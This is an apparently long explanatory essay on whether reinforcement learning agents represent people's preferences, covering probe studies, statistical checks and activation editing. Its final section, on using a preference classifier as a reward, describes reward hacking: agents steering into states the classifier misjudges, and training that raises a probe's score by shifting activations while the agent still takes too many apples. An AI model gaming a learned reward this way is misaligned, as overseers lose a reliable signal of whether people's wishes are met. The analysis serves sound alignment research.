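Neither environment in the follow-up included a version of the no-penalty control, which in Doom would have been an agent that the monster's attacks couldn't harm. The team compared agents with images, whereas the best evidence in the original came from comparing one agent with another. So the follow-up casts doubt on how useful the activations are, but it doesn't test the original claim about the effect of the penalty.

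### Two accounts of the fence

In the paper, the agent controls the fence, but in the post the person does. When the agent takes too many apples, the person gets angry and activates the fence, which gives the agent a negative reward. In this version, the preference is the number of apples that triggers this, and the agent is supposed to collect just fewer than that.

When a good agent predicts that one more apple will make the person angry, it drives the person off in one world and stops taking apples in the other, depending on who holds the switch. A probe for that prediction could score 0.93 in both worlds.

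The post also says the environment is the one used in the 2020 paper, so the description may be a mistake. If the description is accurate, the two sets of numbers come from different environments, and the second experiment is not strictly a repetition of the first.

### Too easy or too hard

A reader of the post suggested that the choice of environment might explain the negative results. Some preferences are so simple that a classifier can learn them directly from the environment, and "too many apples" looks like one of these. Others, such as how sublime a haiku is, would probably confuse both the classifier and the agent. Only preferences between these extremes would let the agent learn something that a classifier trained on the environment could not easily find. The reader asked why the team thought their environments were in this middle range.

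Jurić, a team member, agreed with the idea and thought the grid was probably one of the easy cases. The team had chosen the preferences mostly by intuition and adjusted its approach as results came in. Jurić thought Volpato had suggested studying which kinds of environment lead agents to learn preferences by default, but the project ended before anyone did.

The suggestion is plausible, but it could be used to explain away any result, because an environment could be called middle-range whenever the activations beat the image and too easy or too hard whenever they don't. A real test needs an independent measure of difficulty. Researchers could train image classifiers on 50, 500 and 5,000 labels and see how quickly they improve. A preference that the image classifier learns from 50 labels is too easy to show any advantage for the agent. The advantage should be largest for a preference that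 takes the classifier thousands of labels to learn but clearly affects the agent's reward. Researchers could then write down the prediction before looking at the activations.

For the agent to learn the preference, its reward has to depend on that preference often enough over many steps of training, but this experience requires no human labels. In the grid, the agent could bump into the person's limit thousands of times, while the classifier saw only 50 labelled moments. This advantage is the method's main appeal, and it should grow as the preference gets harder to see in a picture, provided that the consequences for the agent stay just as clear.

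### What 500 test cases can settle

How seriously to take these differences depends on how much an AUC would vary if Wichers drew another 500 cases. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for its standard error, which is the typical size of this variation. They were writing for radiologists, who wanted to compare ways of telling diseased patients from healthy ones. If A is the AUC, n₁ the number of positive cases and n₀ the number of negative ones, then

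SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }.

Q₁ is the chance that two random positive cases both score above one random negative case, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive case scores above two random negative ones. They account for the overlap between the pairs that make up an AUC. With 250 cases of each kind there are 62,500 pairs, but one odd case affects 250 of them, so the pairs provide much less information than 62,500 independent observations would.

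Both quantities depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error hardly changes between several common distributions. They recommended a simple approximation that errs slightly on the cautious side: Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.90 these come to 0.818 and 0.853. With 250 cases of each kind,

SE = √[ (0.09 + 249 × 0.0082 + 249 × 0.0426) / 62,500 ] ≈ 0.014.

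An AUC of 0.90 from one run could easily have been 0.88 or 0.92 with other test cases. The standard error is 0.012 at an AUC of 0.93 and 0.020 at 0.80. For two AUCs measured on separate sets of cases, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: activations and image | 0.13 | 0.023 | 5.6 |
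| Original: agents with and without the penalty | 0.14 | 0.023 | 6.0 |
| Follow-up in the grid: fine-tuning and image | 0.02 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| Follow-up in Doom: fine-tuning and image | 0 | 0.027 | 0 |

By the usual rough standard, chance is unlikely to explain a difference when the ratio is above 2. The two main differences in the original are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in which cases were tested, while a gap of 0.02 in one run would not be evidence of a real difference. By Hanley and McNeil's formula for sample size, a study needs about 63 cases of each kind for each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.80 and 0.93, and about 1,670 to detect one between 0.89 and 0.91.

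The Doom result is stronger than "no significant difference" might suggest. If the agent's network had offered an advantage of 0.13 there, the team would almost certainly have seen it. The result can't exclude a small advantage, up to about 0.05 in a single run.

These figures assume that half the 500 cases are positive, but Wichers does not report the actual proportion. If only 50 were of one kind, the standard error at an AUC of 0.90 would be between 0.016 and 0.030, depending on which kind was scarce. In the worse case, the original difference of 0.13 would still be nearly three standard errors. The training set would also be imbalanced, so the classifier might have seen only five examples of the rarer kind.

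On the other hand, classifiers scored on the same cases tend to do badly on the same ones, so the errors in their AUCs partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. This is why Hanley and McNeil warned that the sample sizes they gave do not apply to paired comparisons. If the errors in the follow-up's two grid scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would be 0.014 instead of 0.020.

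Averaging over 10 runs may also help, but how much depends on what changed between runs. If each run used a new set of 500 test cases, the standard error of the 0.02 difference would shrink to about 0.006, and fine-tuning's small advantage would look real. If the team reused the same 500 cases, averaging would reduce the random variation from training but not from the choice of test cases. Either way, an advantage of 0.02 would be of little practical use.

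### Fifty labels and a rising baseline

The formula treats the classifier as fixed and accounts only for how well the test cases measure its performance, although a different 50 training examples would have produced a different classifier. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, a medical statistics paper, distinguishes the true performance of one fixed classifier from the average performance over all the training sets of the same size that might have been drawn. The claim that an agent's activations make preferences easier to learn is about that average, but a single draw of 50 examples, which may be a lucky one, shows only how one classifier performs.

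This source of variation can be large. *Increasing transparency in machine learning through bootstrap simulation and shapely additive explanations* reports AUCs from 0.771 to 0.947 for the same method on the same clinical data, with different random divisions into training and test sets. These are the extremes over many divisions, so the typical variation was smaller, and a study of patients is a poor guide to the exact size of the effect in the apple-and-fence experiment. Still, two research groups using the same method and data could have reported results that far apart because of the random division alone.

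Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured such effects on five standard tasks by repeating the training up to 200 times and changing one source of randomness at a time. The choice of data contributed the most variance. The random starting weights usually contributed less than half as much, and the search for good training settings added about as much as the starting weights. The total was similar in size to many of the published improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible and asking how often one method would beat the other in a single run. If fine-tuning had a true advantage of 0.02 in the grid, it would win about 84% of the time if only the test set varied, assuming separate test sets, and less often if the 50 training labels varied too.

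These sources of variation bear on the most puzzling number in the follow-up, the AUC of the baseline image classifier, which was 0.80 in the original and 0.89 in the repetition. The agent's score fell only from 0.93 to 0.91, so the classifier's improvement accounts for 0.09 of the 0.11 by which the agent's advantage shrank.

Chance could explain the rise from 0.80 to 0.89, but it isn't a very convincing explanation. With balanced classes, the rise is 3.6 standard errors, counting only sampling error from the test cases. If one class had only 50 test cases, it could be as low as 1.8, and chance variation in the 50 training labels would lower it further. Since the 0.89 is an average over 10 runs, most of the error would have to be in the original 0.80, making it too low.

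A better-trained baseline seems at least as likely an explanation. The follow-up trained its classifiers for up to 500 passes through the data, stopping early if they ceased to improve. An image classifier has far more to learn from 50 examples than one that starts from an agent's activations, so it benefits more from careful training. The paper's result could therefore be partly due to a weak baseline. Bouthillier and colleagues cite similar cases in several areas of machine learning, where a fairer choice of settings changed the conclusion of a comparison. Early stopping could also have inflated the new scores a little, if the follow-up used the same 500 examples to decide when to stop and to calculate the AUC.

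The third candidate is the fence. If the person controlled it in the follow-up, the label no longer had to cover people who had been scared off and depended only on whether the agent had passed a certain number of apples. Such a label is probably easier to learn from an image. The team published its code, so someone could check which version the team ran and train the old and new baselines in the same world.

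If the image classifier was undertrained, little remains of the original paper's claim that activations beat the image. Its other claim, which rests on the no-penalty control, is less affected because that control compares two agents' activations, and a better image classifier would change neither result. But if more careful training can raise the image's score from 0.80 to 0.89, it might also raise the score for the second agent's activations from 0.79, by an unknown amount. Repeating the comparison between agents with several agents of each kind, the same test moments and a well-tuned classifier would take little compute by current standards, and would settle more than testing another environment.

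### No direct replication since

Nobody appears to have published such a repetition by December 2026. The closest later experiment is in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), which started with an agent trained by imitation. It fed the output of the agent's network into a reward model, a second network trained on comparisons between pairs of behaviours to predict which one was preferred. It also trained reward models on random projections, which are arbitrary mixtures of the original observations. The reward models that used the agent's network did better than these at every number of comparisons tested.

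This supports the idea that a trained agent's activations are a good starting point for predicting preferences. It is weak evidence about task-only training, because the agent had learned by copying behaviour, and behaviour worth copying may already reflect what people prefer. The preferences were also about how the agent should behave, not about the wishes of someone it met in its environment. And random projections are easier to beat than a well-trained image classifier, the comparison that caused problems in the follow-up.

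Other researchers have probed agents more carefully than either apple experiment did, but for different information. Bush and colleagues trained each of their Sokoban probes from five random starting points and gave some of them a patch of nine squares instead of one, so that a probe's success would not depend on one lucky run or too narrow a view. They were looking for the agent's own plans. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer to studying what an agent knows about other people, because it looks at a driving agent's predictions about the vehicles around it. But a prediction that a car will pull out is about what its driver will do, not whether the driver wants the agent to give way.

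## Other probes of trained agents, and what a probe can show

Two years before the apple experiment, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for signs of other agents' goals in networks trained only on a shared task. Three agents move around a flat space with three landmarks. They share a reward that is higher when every landmark has an agent close by and lower when agents collide, so they do best when each agent covers a different landmark. Each agent sees its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and other agents, but not how the others are moving. It also has no memory, so it has to judge where the others are heading from a single snapshot.

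After 100,000 episodes of training, Matiisen and colleagues recorded another 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they trained a separate linear probe to predict from one agent's network which of three landmarks another agent would end up covering. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50–70% of the time on episodes held back for testing, compared with 33% for guessing. They beat guessing from the first step and improved as the episode went on. Probes on the second hidden layer and the raw observations were less accurate, and probes on the agent's actions did no better than random noise.

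As with the apple agent, the hidden layer can't contain information that the observations lack, so it must have put the coordinates into a form that a linear readout can use. Agents probably tend to head for a landmark near them, and finding which of two landmarks is nearer requires multiplying coordinates together, which a linear readout of the raw coordinates can't do. A hidden layer that computed only which agents were nearest to which landmarks might therefore do well on this test.

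Some of the score could also come from the agent's own plan. If the three agents always ended up at different landmarks, someone who knew only this agent's destination could guess another's correctly half the time. That would account for the bottom of the 50–70% range, but not the top.

The readout predicts a destination, which is closer to an intention than to a preference. The agents all have the same reward, so they want the same thing and differ only in which part of the job each will do.

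### Goals that agents learn by habit

Under the standard training algorithm, the readouts scored much higher, for a bad reason. The agents had settled into fixed roles. In the run that the paper describes in detail, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, so a readout that always answered "landmark 3" would be right almost every time without using the hidden layer at all. This is the class-imbalance problem: when one answer is far more common than the others, high accuracy shows very little. (The AUC is not open to it in the same way, since a probe that gives every case the same score gets 0.5.)

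Matiisen and colleagues fixed the problem by shuffling the agents at the start of each training episode. The order of the agents determines where each one's data appear in the others' input, so after shuffling, no agent could rely on the partner in a given slot going to a given landmark. The 50–70% figure comes from agents trained this way.

The fixed roles also caused trouble with new partners. Matiisen and colleagues teamed one trained agent with two simple programs, called "Sheldon" agents, each of which always went straight to its own landmark. The trained agent had to cover the remaining landmark. The table shows how often each trained agent covered each landmark in successful episodes with its usual partners, and how often the new team succeeded when that landmark was the one left free.

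| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | usual share 74%, success 65% | usual share 25%, success 42% | usual share 1%, success 3% |
| Agent 2 | usual share 25%, success 28% | usual share 75%, success 75% | usual share 0%, success 2% |
| Agent 3 | usual share 1%, success 5% | usual share 0%, success 2% | usual share 99%, success 78% |

With their usual partners, the agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. They did better when the free landmark was their favourite, at 65–78%, presumably because the Sheldon agents were reliable. When the free landmark was one they had rarely covered, they succeeded in only 2–5% of episodes. The task was no harder in these episodes. The trained agent could see the other two agents on their landmarks but still did not go to the empty one.

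The study gives only indirect evidence that the agents represented their partners' goals but couldn't use that information flexibly. The informative readouts come from shuffled agents, which did about equally well with familiar partners and with Sheldon agents, while the failures come from unshuffled ones. The study does establish that a readout tested among familiar partners can be a poor guide to behaviour among strangers. In the unshuffled teams, agent 3's destination was the easiest to read, but agent 3 was among the least able to adapt.

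The unshuffled agents had something like a convention about who goes where, which they could follow without attending to anyone's goals. Training each agent alongside an ensemble of differently initialised partners improved results among trained agents but did not close the gap with strangers. Sharing one network among all three agents improved results with strangers but worsened them among the trained agents.

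### An agent that tracks what another can see

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) gave their agent a stronger reason to keep track of another agent. They adapted an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee obtained more food when a dominant one could not see the food. In their grid world, a dominant agent faces one of four directions, and a piece of food lies nearby. The learning agent gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant agent cannot see, loses 1,000 for eating food that it can see, and loses 0.1 for every step it takes. The large penalty represents the punishment a real animal would expect. To choose well, the learning agent has to combine the dominant agent's position and direction with the location of the food.

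Labash and colleagues trained agents that saw the world either as a fixed map or from their own viewpoint, and that moved either by compass direction or by going forward, back, left or right. Of the four combinations, only the agent that saw and moved relative to itself learned the task well. Across every permitted starting arrangement, it ate the food in 93% of the cases where this was safe and avoided it in 99% of the cases where the dominant could see the food. One of the other agents ate the food in only 33% of the safe cases.

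The same network, without its memory, was also trained on the visual judgement alone, with a correct answer supplied for each picture and no need to move. It passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training with the map, but reached only about 83% after twenty with the agent's own viewpoint. The map made it easier to work out what the dominant could see, yet agents learned to act on this information when they had their own viewpoint instead. Labash and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of turning what the agent sees into movement. An agent with its own viewpoint can follow a simple rule, such as moving forward when food is straight ahead, while an agent with a map must also consider which way it is facing.

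They then trained linear probes on each layer to predict whether the dominant could see the food. The probes succeeded in three of the four kinds of agent, with accuracy highest in the later layers and slightly lower near the output. Since only one kind of agent performed well, at least two kinds did worse at the task even though a probe could read the information from their layers. This is better evidence of a gap between representing something and acting on it than the landmark study provides, because the probe scores and the behaviour come from the same agents.

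The dominant presumably wants the food whether or not it can see it, but the successful agent left the food alone only when it would have lost 1,000 points for taking it. The agent had learned when a sanction would follow, which here depends on where the dominant is looking. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018), which discusses this work, describes the agent as behaving only "as if" it took the dominant's view into account. Labash and colleagues propose calling the agent's skill "level 0" perspective taking, because it had practised the same task for 20 million steps, whereas children and chimpanzees pass such tests without training on them.

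### Few probes of preferences since 2024

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a probe that reads another party's preferences from an agent trained only on a task, though a few recent studies come close.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* tested whether probes of a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning could predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They predicted this better than probes of the raw input, even when the policy had trained on as few as 100 traffic scenes. With more training, the advantage shrank at the longer horizons but largely held at one second. The paper suggests that the policy was discarding information about the more distant future and concentrating on its own route, which fits the earlier argument that an agent has little reason to keep information its reward doesn't require. In the rare collisions,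 the probe's signal for the other vehicle peaked only in the last second, probably too late to avoid the crash.

In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) trained agents against varied opponents in a simplified form of poker, a chase game and a foraging game. The agents include several encoders, small networks that summarise what the agent has observed. One encoder learns only to predict the agent's own future rewards. A linear probe of its output identified the agent's opponent with accuracy well above chance in all three games. This supports a central step of the instrumental argument, because a network trained only to predict the agent's own rewards learned to distinguish between other agents. But the probe identified opponents, not their preferences, and the agents were not trained only on the task, because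 the researchers added the prediction objective.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer network only to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing subgoals in a grid world. The subgoals were not in the data, but linear probes could recover them from layers deep in the network. The network had no reward of its own to pursue, so the result is closer to Wentworth's argument about good predictors than to the apple agent's situation.

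*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes mice and artificial agents that learned the same kind of task, in which two partners had to coordinate their timing to get a reward. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* reports that information about the partner became more important in the agents' networks as coordination improved, and that performance dropped sharply when the researchers disrupted units involved in cooperation. These agents do use information about their partners, but they only need to know when the partner will act. Their preferences never conflict, because both partners benefit from the same outcome.

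One reason for the shortage may be that researchers who want an agent to understand its partners usually build that understanding in. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts its method, which explicitly teaches agents to predict others' beliefs, with training agents to solve a task and hoping that such understanding results. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a reason not to rely on the task alone. An agent rewarded for working with many different partners can settle on one compromise policy that works tolerably with all of them, because that is easier to learn than adapting to each. In a small signalling game, they found that such an agent fell further behind their method as the number of training partners grew. Their method uses a network trained on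 labelled intentions to infer what the partner is doing, then selects a policy to suit.

This means a more varied environment may not lead agents to model preferences. Variety makes a model of the partner more useful but harder to learn, and training may end with a policy that ignores the differences between partners.

### Whether the probe or the network does the work

Even if someone published a preference probe with an excellent score, the probe might have learned to compute the preference itself rather than detect it in the agent's network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this risk, using probes that identify parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language network.

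A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but its answers are arbitrary. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. The network could not have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

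A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the larger one could have done so by memorising. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

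When selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe relied on the intended property or on something spurious, as Barez and colleagues explain. The network may still contain the information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects to how Hewitt and Liang construct theirs. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it must have the same label everywhere. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, and how well a probe memorises may reveal little about how it solves a task that depends on context.

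For a reinforcement learning agent, the control has to target whatever shortcut is available in the agent's environment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) targets such a shortcut in language models. Its probes predicted which of a model's intermediate states would lead to success when transplanted. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the sequence. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, which preserved the effect of position but removed any other relationship between states and labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were detecting more than position.

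In the apple world, the obvious shortcut is the number of apples the agent has collected. The matching control would shuffle the labels "content" and "angry" among moments with the same count and train a new probe. If everyone had the same limit and nobody had yet been scared off, all moments with the same count would already have the same label, so shuffling would change nothing and the selectivity would be zero however high the original AUC was. The control becomes informative once people's limits differ, because the original probe could then beat the shuffled one only if the activations distinguished a patient person from an impatient one at the same count.

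A linear probe can also do surprisingly well on an untrained network, because even a layer with random weights mixes its inputs in nonlinear ways, and some of these mixtures will happen to be useful to the probe. In the landmark study, the first hidden layer turns 14 input numbers into 128, so a random layer of the same size might also make it easier to read who is nearest to which landmark. Matiisen and colleagues compared the hidden layers with the observations, the actions and random noise, but they did not report results for an untrained network, so it is hard to know how much of the hidden layers' advantage over the observations is due to training.

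Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues ran this control by probing a randomly initialised encoder with the same design as their trained one. They reasoned that even an untrained encoder with memory compresses the history of a game in ways that a classifier can exploit. The trained encoder did consistently better in all three games. In poker the random encoder stayed near chance, so nearly all the information about the opponent there came from training. The no-penalty agent in the apple experiment is a stricter control of the same kind, because it was also trained.

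### Changing what the agent represents

None of these controls shows that the agent acts on the information the probe finds. Showing that requires editing the agent's activations, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. They wanted to know whether that agent had learned to plan, even though it had no built-in model of the game.

Their probes give each square of the board one of five labels, either the direction from which the agent will next step onto it or "never". A second set of probes labels each square with the direction in which a box will next leave it, or "never". Each probe uses only 32 numbers from the matching location in the network and has 160 parameters, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself.

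To steer the agent away from the short route, they added the "never" direction at the squares along that route. They also added the direction for the first step of the long route at its starting square. Each edit changed the activations g at a square to g + w, where w is the probe's weight vector for the desired label. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. This criterion is demanding because an agent that was merely confused by the edit would not solve the level.

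The results for the network's last layer appeared earlier. The table shows the other two.

| | Probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's own route, layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Route of a box, layer 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Route of a box, layer 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |

The random edits sent the agent along the long route in about 30% of cases, so the 56% success rate for boxes in the first layer is much weaker evidence than it looks on its own. The evidence for the agent's own route is strong in every layer.

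Bush and colleagues also tested whether the representation changed over time as a plan would. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes predicted its future path with steadily increasing accuracy, as if the agent were using the time to improve its plan. Among copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans were easier to read with probes also solved more additional levels when given time to wait. Each of these results has other possible explanations, but few of those would also explain why adding a particular direction to the agent's activations sends it down a particular corridor.

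*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* applied a similar edit to a prediction about somebody else, which makes it more relevant to preferences. The researchers changed the policy's representation of another vehicle's future position, usually so that it would cross the policy's own path. The reinforcement learning policy's plan changed in 37 of 58 cases. The researchers read the plan with another probe, from a later layer, so the experiment shows that information about other vehicles influences a later representation of the route. Unlike the Sokoban experiment, it did not test whether the edit also changed the agent's actions.

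Disrupting units, as in the work with mice and artificial agents, shows that they matter to the task if performance falls, but it does not by itself show what they represent. An edit with a specific, predicted effect is more informative, because such an effect is much less likely to occur by accident.

### How to test a preference probe

A comparable test of preferences could use the version of the apple world suggested earlier, in which people have different limits that the agent can see, but with no fence. Researchers would train some agents with the penalty for angering the person and some without it. They would keep only the probes that outperform all three controls: probes trained on the image, on an untrained network, and on shuffled labels.

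The edit would then add the probe's direction for "about to get angry" while the person was calm. With the invented rewards used earlier, a good agent should take an apple as long as the chance of anger is below about 0.37. This makes it possible to predict how large the edit has to be. A logistic probe, a common kind of linear probe, converts its score into a probability p through

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = w·h + b,

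where h is the activations, w the probe's weights and b a constant. Adding αw to the activations raises the score by α‖w‖². If the probe starts at a probability of 0.1, its score is −2.2, and at 0.37 it is −0.5. The agent should therefore go on taking apples under small edits and stop once the edit has raised the score by about 1.7. In the opposite test, with the person at a probability of 0.8, lowering the score by about 1.9 should make the agent start taking apples again.

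Real results would not match these figures exactly. The probe's direction may overlap only partly with the one the agent uses, and large edits can push a network into states that never occurred in training. Still, a switch from taking to waiting at roughly the predicted edit strength would be much better evidence than just any change in behaviour at any strength.

The test needs several comparisons:

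- Random directions of the same length should have much less effect.
- The direction for "many apples collected" should not have the same effect once people's limits vary, or the agent may be relying on a count after all.
- The same kind of edit should do little to the agents trained without the penalty, since anger makes no difference to their reward.
- The edited agent should still move around normally and avoid obstacles. An agent that froze would also stop taking apples.

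An agent that passed might still be using only a forecast of the person's reaction. To look for something closer to what the person wants, the researchers could use the earlier pair of neighbours. One wants the apples left on the tree and the other wants quiet, so their reactions differ only when the agent picks silently. The researchers would fit a probe to tell the two apart using only moments when the agent was picking noisily, then add the probe's "wants the apples" direction when the agent was about to pick silently beside the neighbour who wants quiet.

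If the agent now held back, the same representation would be guiding its behaviour in both situations, including the one the probe was not trained on. An experiment of this kind could establish little more than that, and the experimenters could call the representation a preference only because they had programmed the neighbours themselves.

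## Using the preference classifier as a reward

A probe that reads a preference from an agent's network does nothing to make the agent respect it. Wichers proposed to close this gap by turning the classifier into the agent's reward, in a loop:

1. Train an agent on an imperfect reward, such as one for collecting apples.
2. Label a few states by whether the person's preference is fulfilled.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts these labels from the agent's activations.
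4. Make the classifier's output the new reward and train the agent further.
5. Repeat with the retrained agent.

In the apple world, the new reward would penalise the fence, because Wichers labelled the person's preference as unfulfilled once the fence had scared them off. The labels bring people's judgements into the reward, so from step 4 onwards the agent is no longer trained only on the task.

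Wichers hoped the loop would need few labels, because the agent would already have learned about the person from far more states than people could label. Wichers also argued that the first reward did not need to be good, because even an agent with bad aims has to understand people well enough to predict when they would shut it down.

These classifiers can learn from little data. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a linear probe intended as a training reward reached a macro-F1 of 0.767 with 50 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. (Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes; 1 is perfect.) But these scores were measured when no model was being trained to satisfy the probe, whereas step 4 trains the agent to satisfy the classifier.

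The classifier's output also can't be the whole reward, because an agent that never took an apple would keep the person content and earn the maximum reward. The designers would have to add the output to the task reward, as Shah and colleagues did with Alice's inferred preferences. The agent could then take apples without a penalty whenever the classifier missed the person's anger.

### How training finds the errors

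Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on random states. In the 1% it gets wrong, the person is angry, but the classifier gives these states higher scores than any state in which the person is content. If an agent goes to the highest-scoring of k random states, it ends up in a misclassified state whenever the k states include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| States the agent can choose from | Chance that it ends up in an error |
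|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

If the agent can stay where it is, it may spend nearly all its time in the 1% of states that the classifier gets wrong. A new test on random states would still show 99% accuracy, but the classifier would be wrong about almost every state the agent visited.

Assuming that the classifier's errors outscore every other state is harsh, but the assumption isn't needed when a task reward is added to the classifier's score. If the classifier scores an angry person as highly as a calm one, the agent will prefer the state with the angry person if it comes with more apples. When the classifier instead mistakes a calm person for an angry one, the agent loses some apples but the person isn't harmed.

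Wichers's proposal was partly a response to this problem, which had appeared in earlier work. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that had no access to the task's true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned to estimate a reward r̂ for each step, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

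exp(Σr̂₁) / [exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)],

where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the total estimated rewards of the two clips. If clip 1's total is higher by 2, the formula predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. The agent trained on r̂ while people went on comparing clips of its latest behaviour. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched the performance of agents trained on the true reward in simulated robotics tasks. Another 900, gathered in under an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

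Agents performed poorly when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips showed only unskilled play, so the network trained on the comparisons learned only part of the true reward. In these tests, a program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so human error can't explain the results.

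Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such damage grows in language models. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for people, so that they could check the true score at any time, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against one of the imitations, the true score rose at first and then fell. When they did this by generating n answers and keeping the one that the imitation scored highest, the true score followed

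R = d(α − βd).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original ones. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best stopping point loses the whole gain. With reinforcement learning, the curve also rose and then fell, but its formula was slightly different.

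Gao and colleagues found that reward models of any size did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The apple world may need far fewer because its labels concern one simple fact, whereas the language models had to follow many kinds of instructions. Still, 50 labels are few for training a reward that an agent will optimise over millions of steps.

More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what M comparisons can achieve. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the answers is relevant to any one prompt. The expected gain in true reward is then at most

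σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the divergence that the designers allow. With p = 1 and K large, going from 50 comparisons to 5,000 raises the limit from 3.0σ to 4.3σ, so a hundred times as many comparisons buy 41% more. The formula also suggests when to stop: K should grow only as fast as log(pM), which means that a classifier with few labels supports only a short round of training.

The slow growth partly helps the loop, because the first labels add the most gain. But the model excludes the effect that Wichers was counting on. It assumes that the true rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers that nobody compared. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, where the reward models had to generalise to new prompts, Aouad and colleagues found that √(log M) still accounted for about 95–99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. They selected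 or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

### A live network or a frozen copy

A classifier that reads activations has a further weakness. If it reads the network being trained, training can raise the score by changing the activations while the agent still takes too many apples. Designers can prevent this by keeping a frozen copy of the old network, running it on whatever the new agent encounters or produces, and having the classifier read the copy. But the copy's activations were useful for telling apart the states that the old agent met, and they may be a poor guide to new ones.

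*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to reduce the model's false claims. A stronger model with web search graded examples, and probes learned to predict those grades from the frozen copy's activations. Reinforcement learning then trained the original model to withdraw or correct its doubtful claims. Its reward came mainly from the probes, and separate checks ensured that the text was readable and on topic.

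The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of these 58 points, 10 came from changes in what the model wrote unaided, 35 from the effect of inserting corrections into the text as it wrote, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The number of claims the model made unaided hardly changed, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. In a check on one training run, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the copy's. Prasad and colleagues say longer training might change this.

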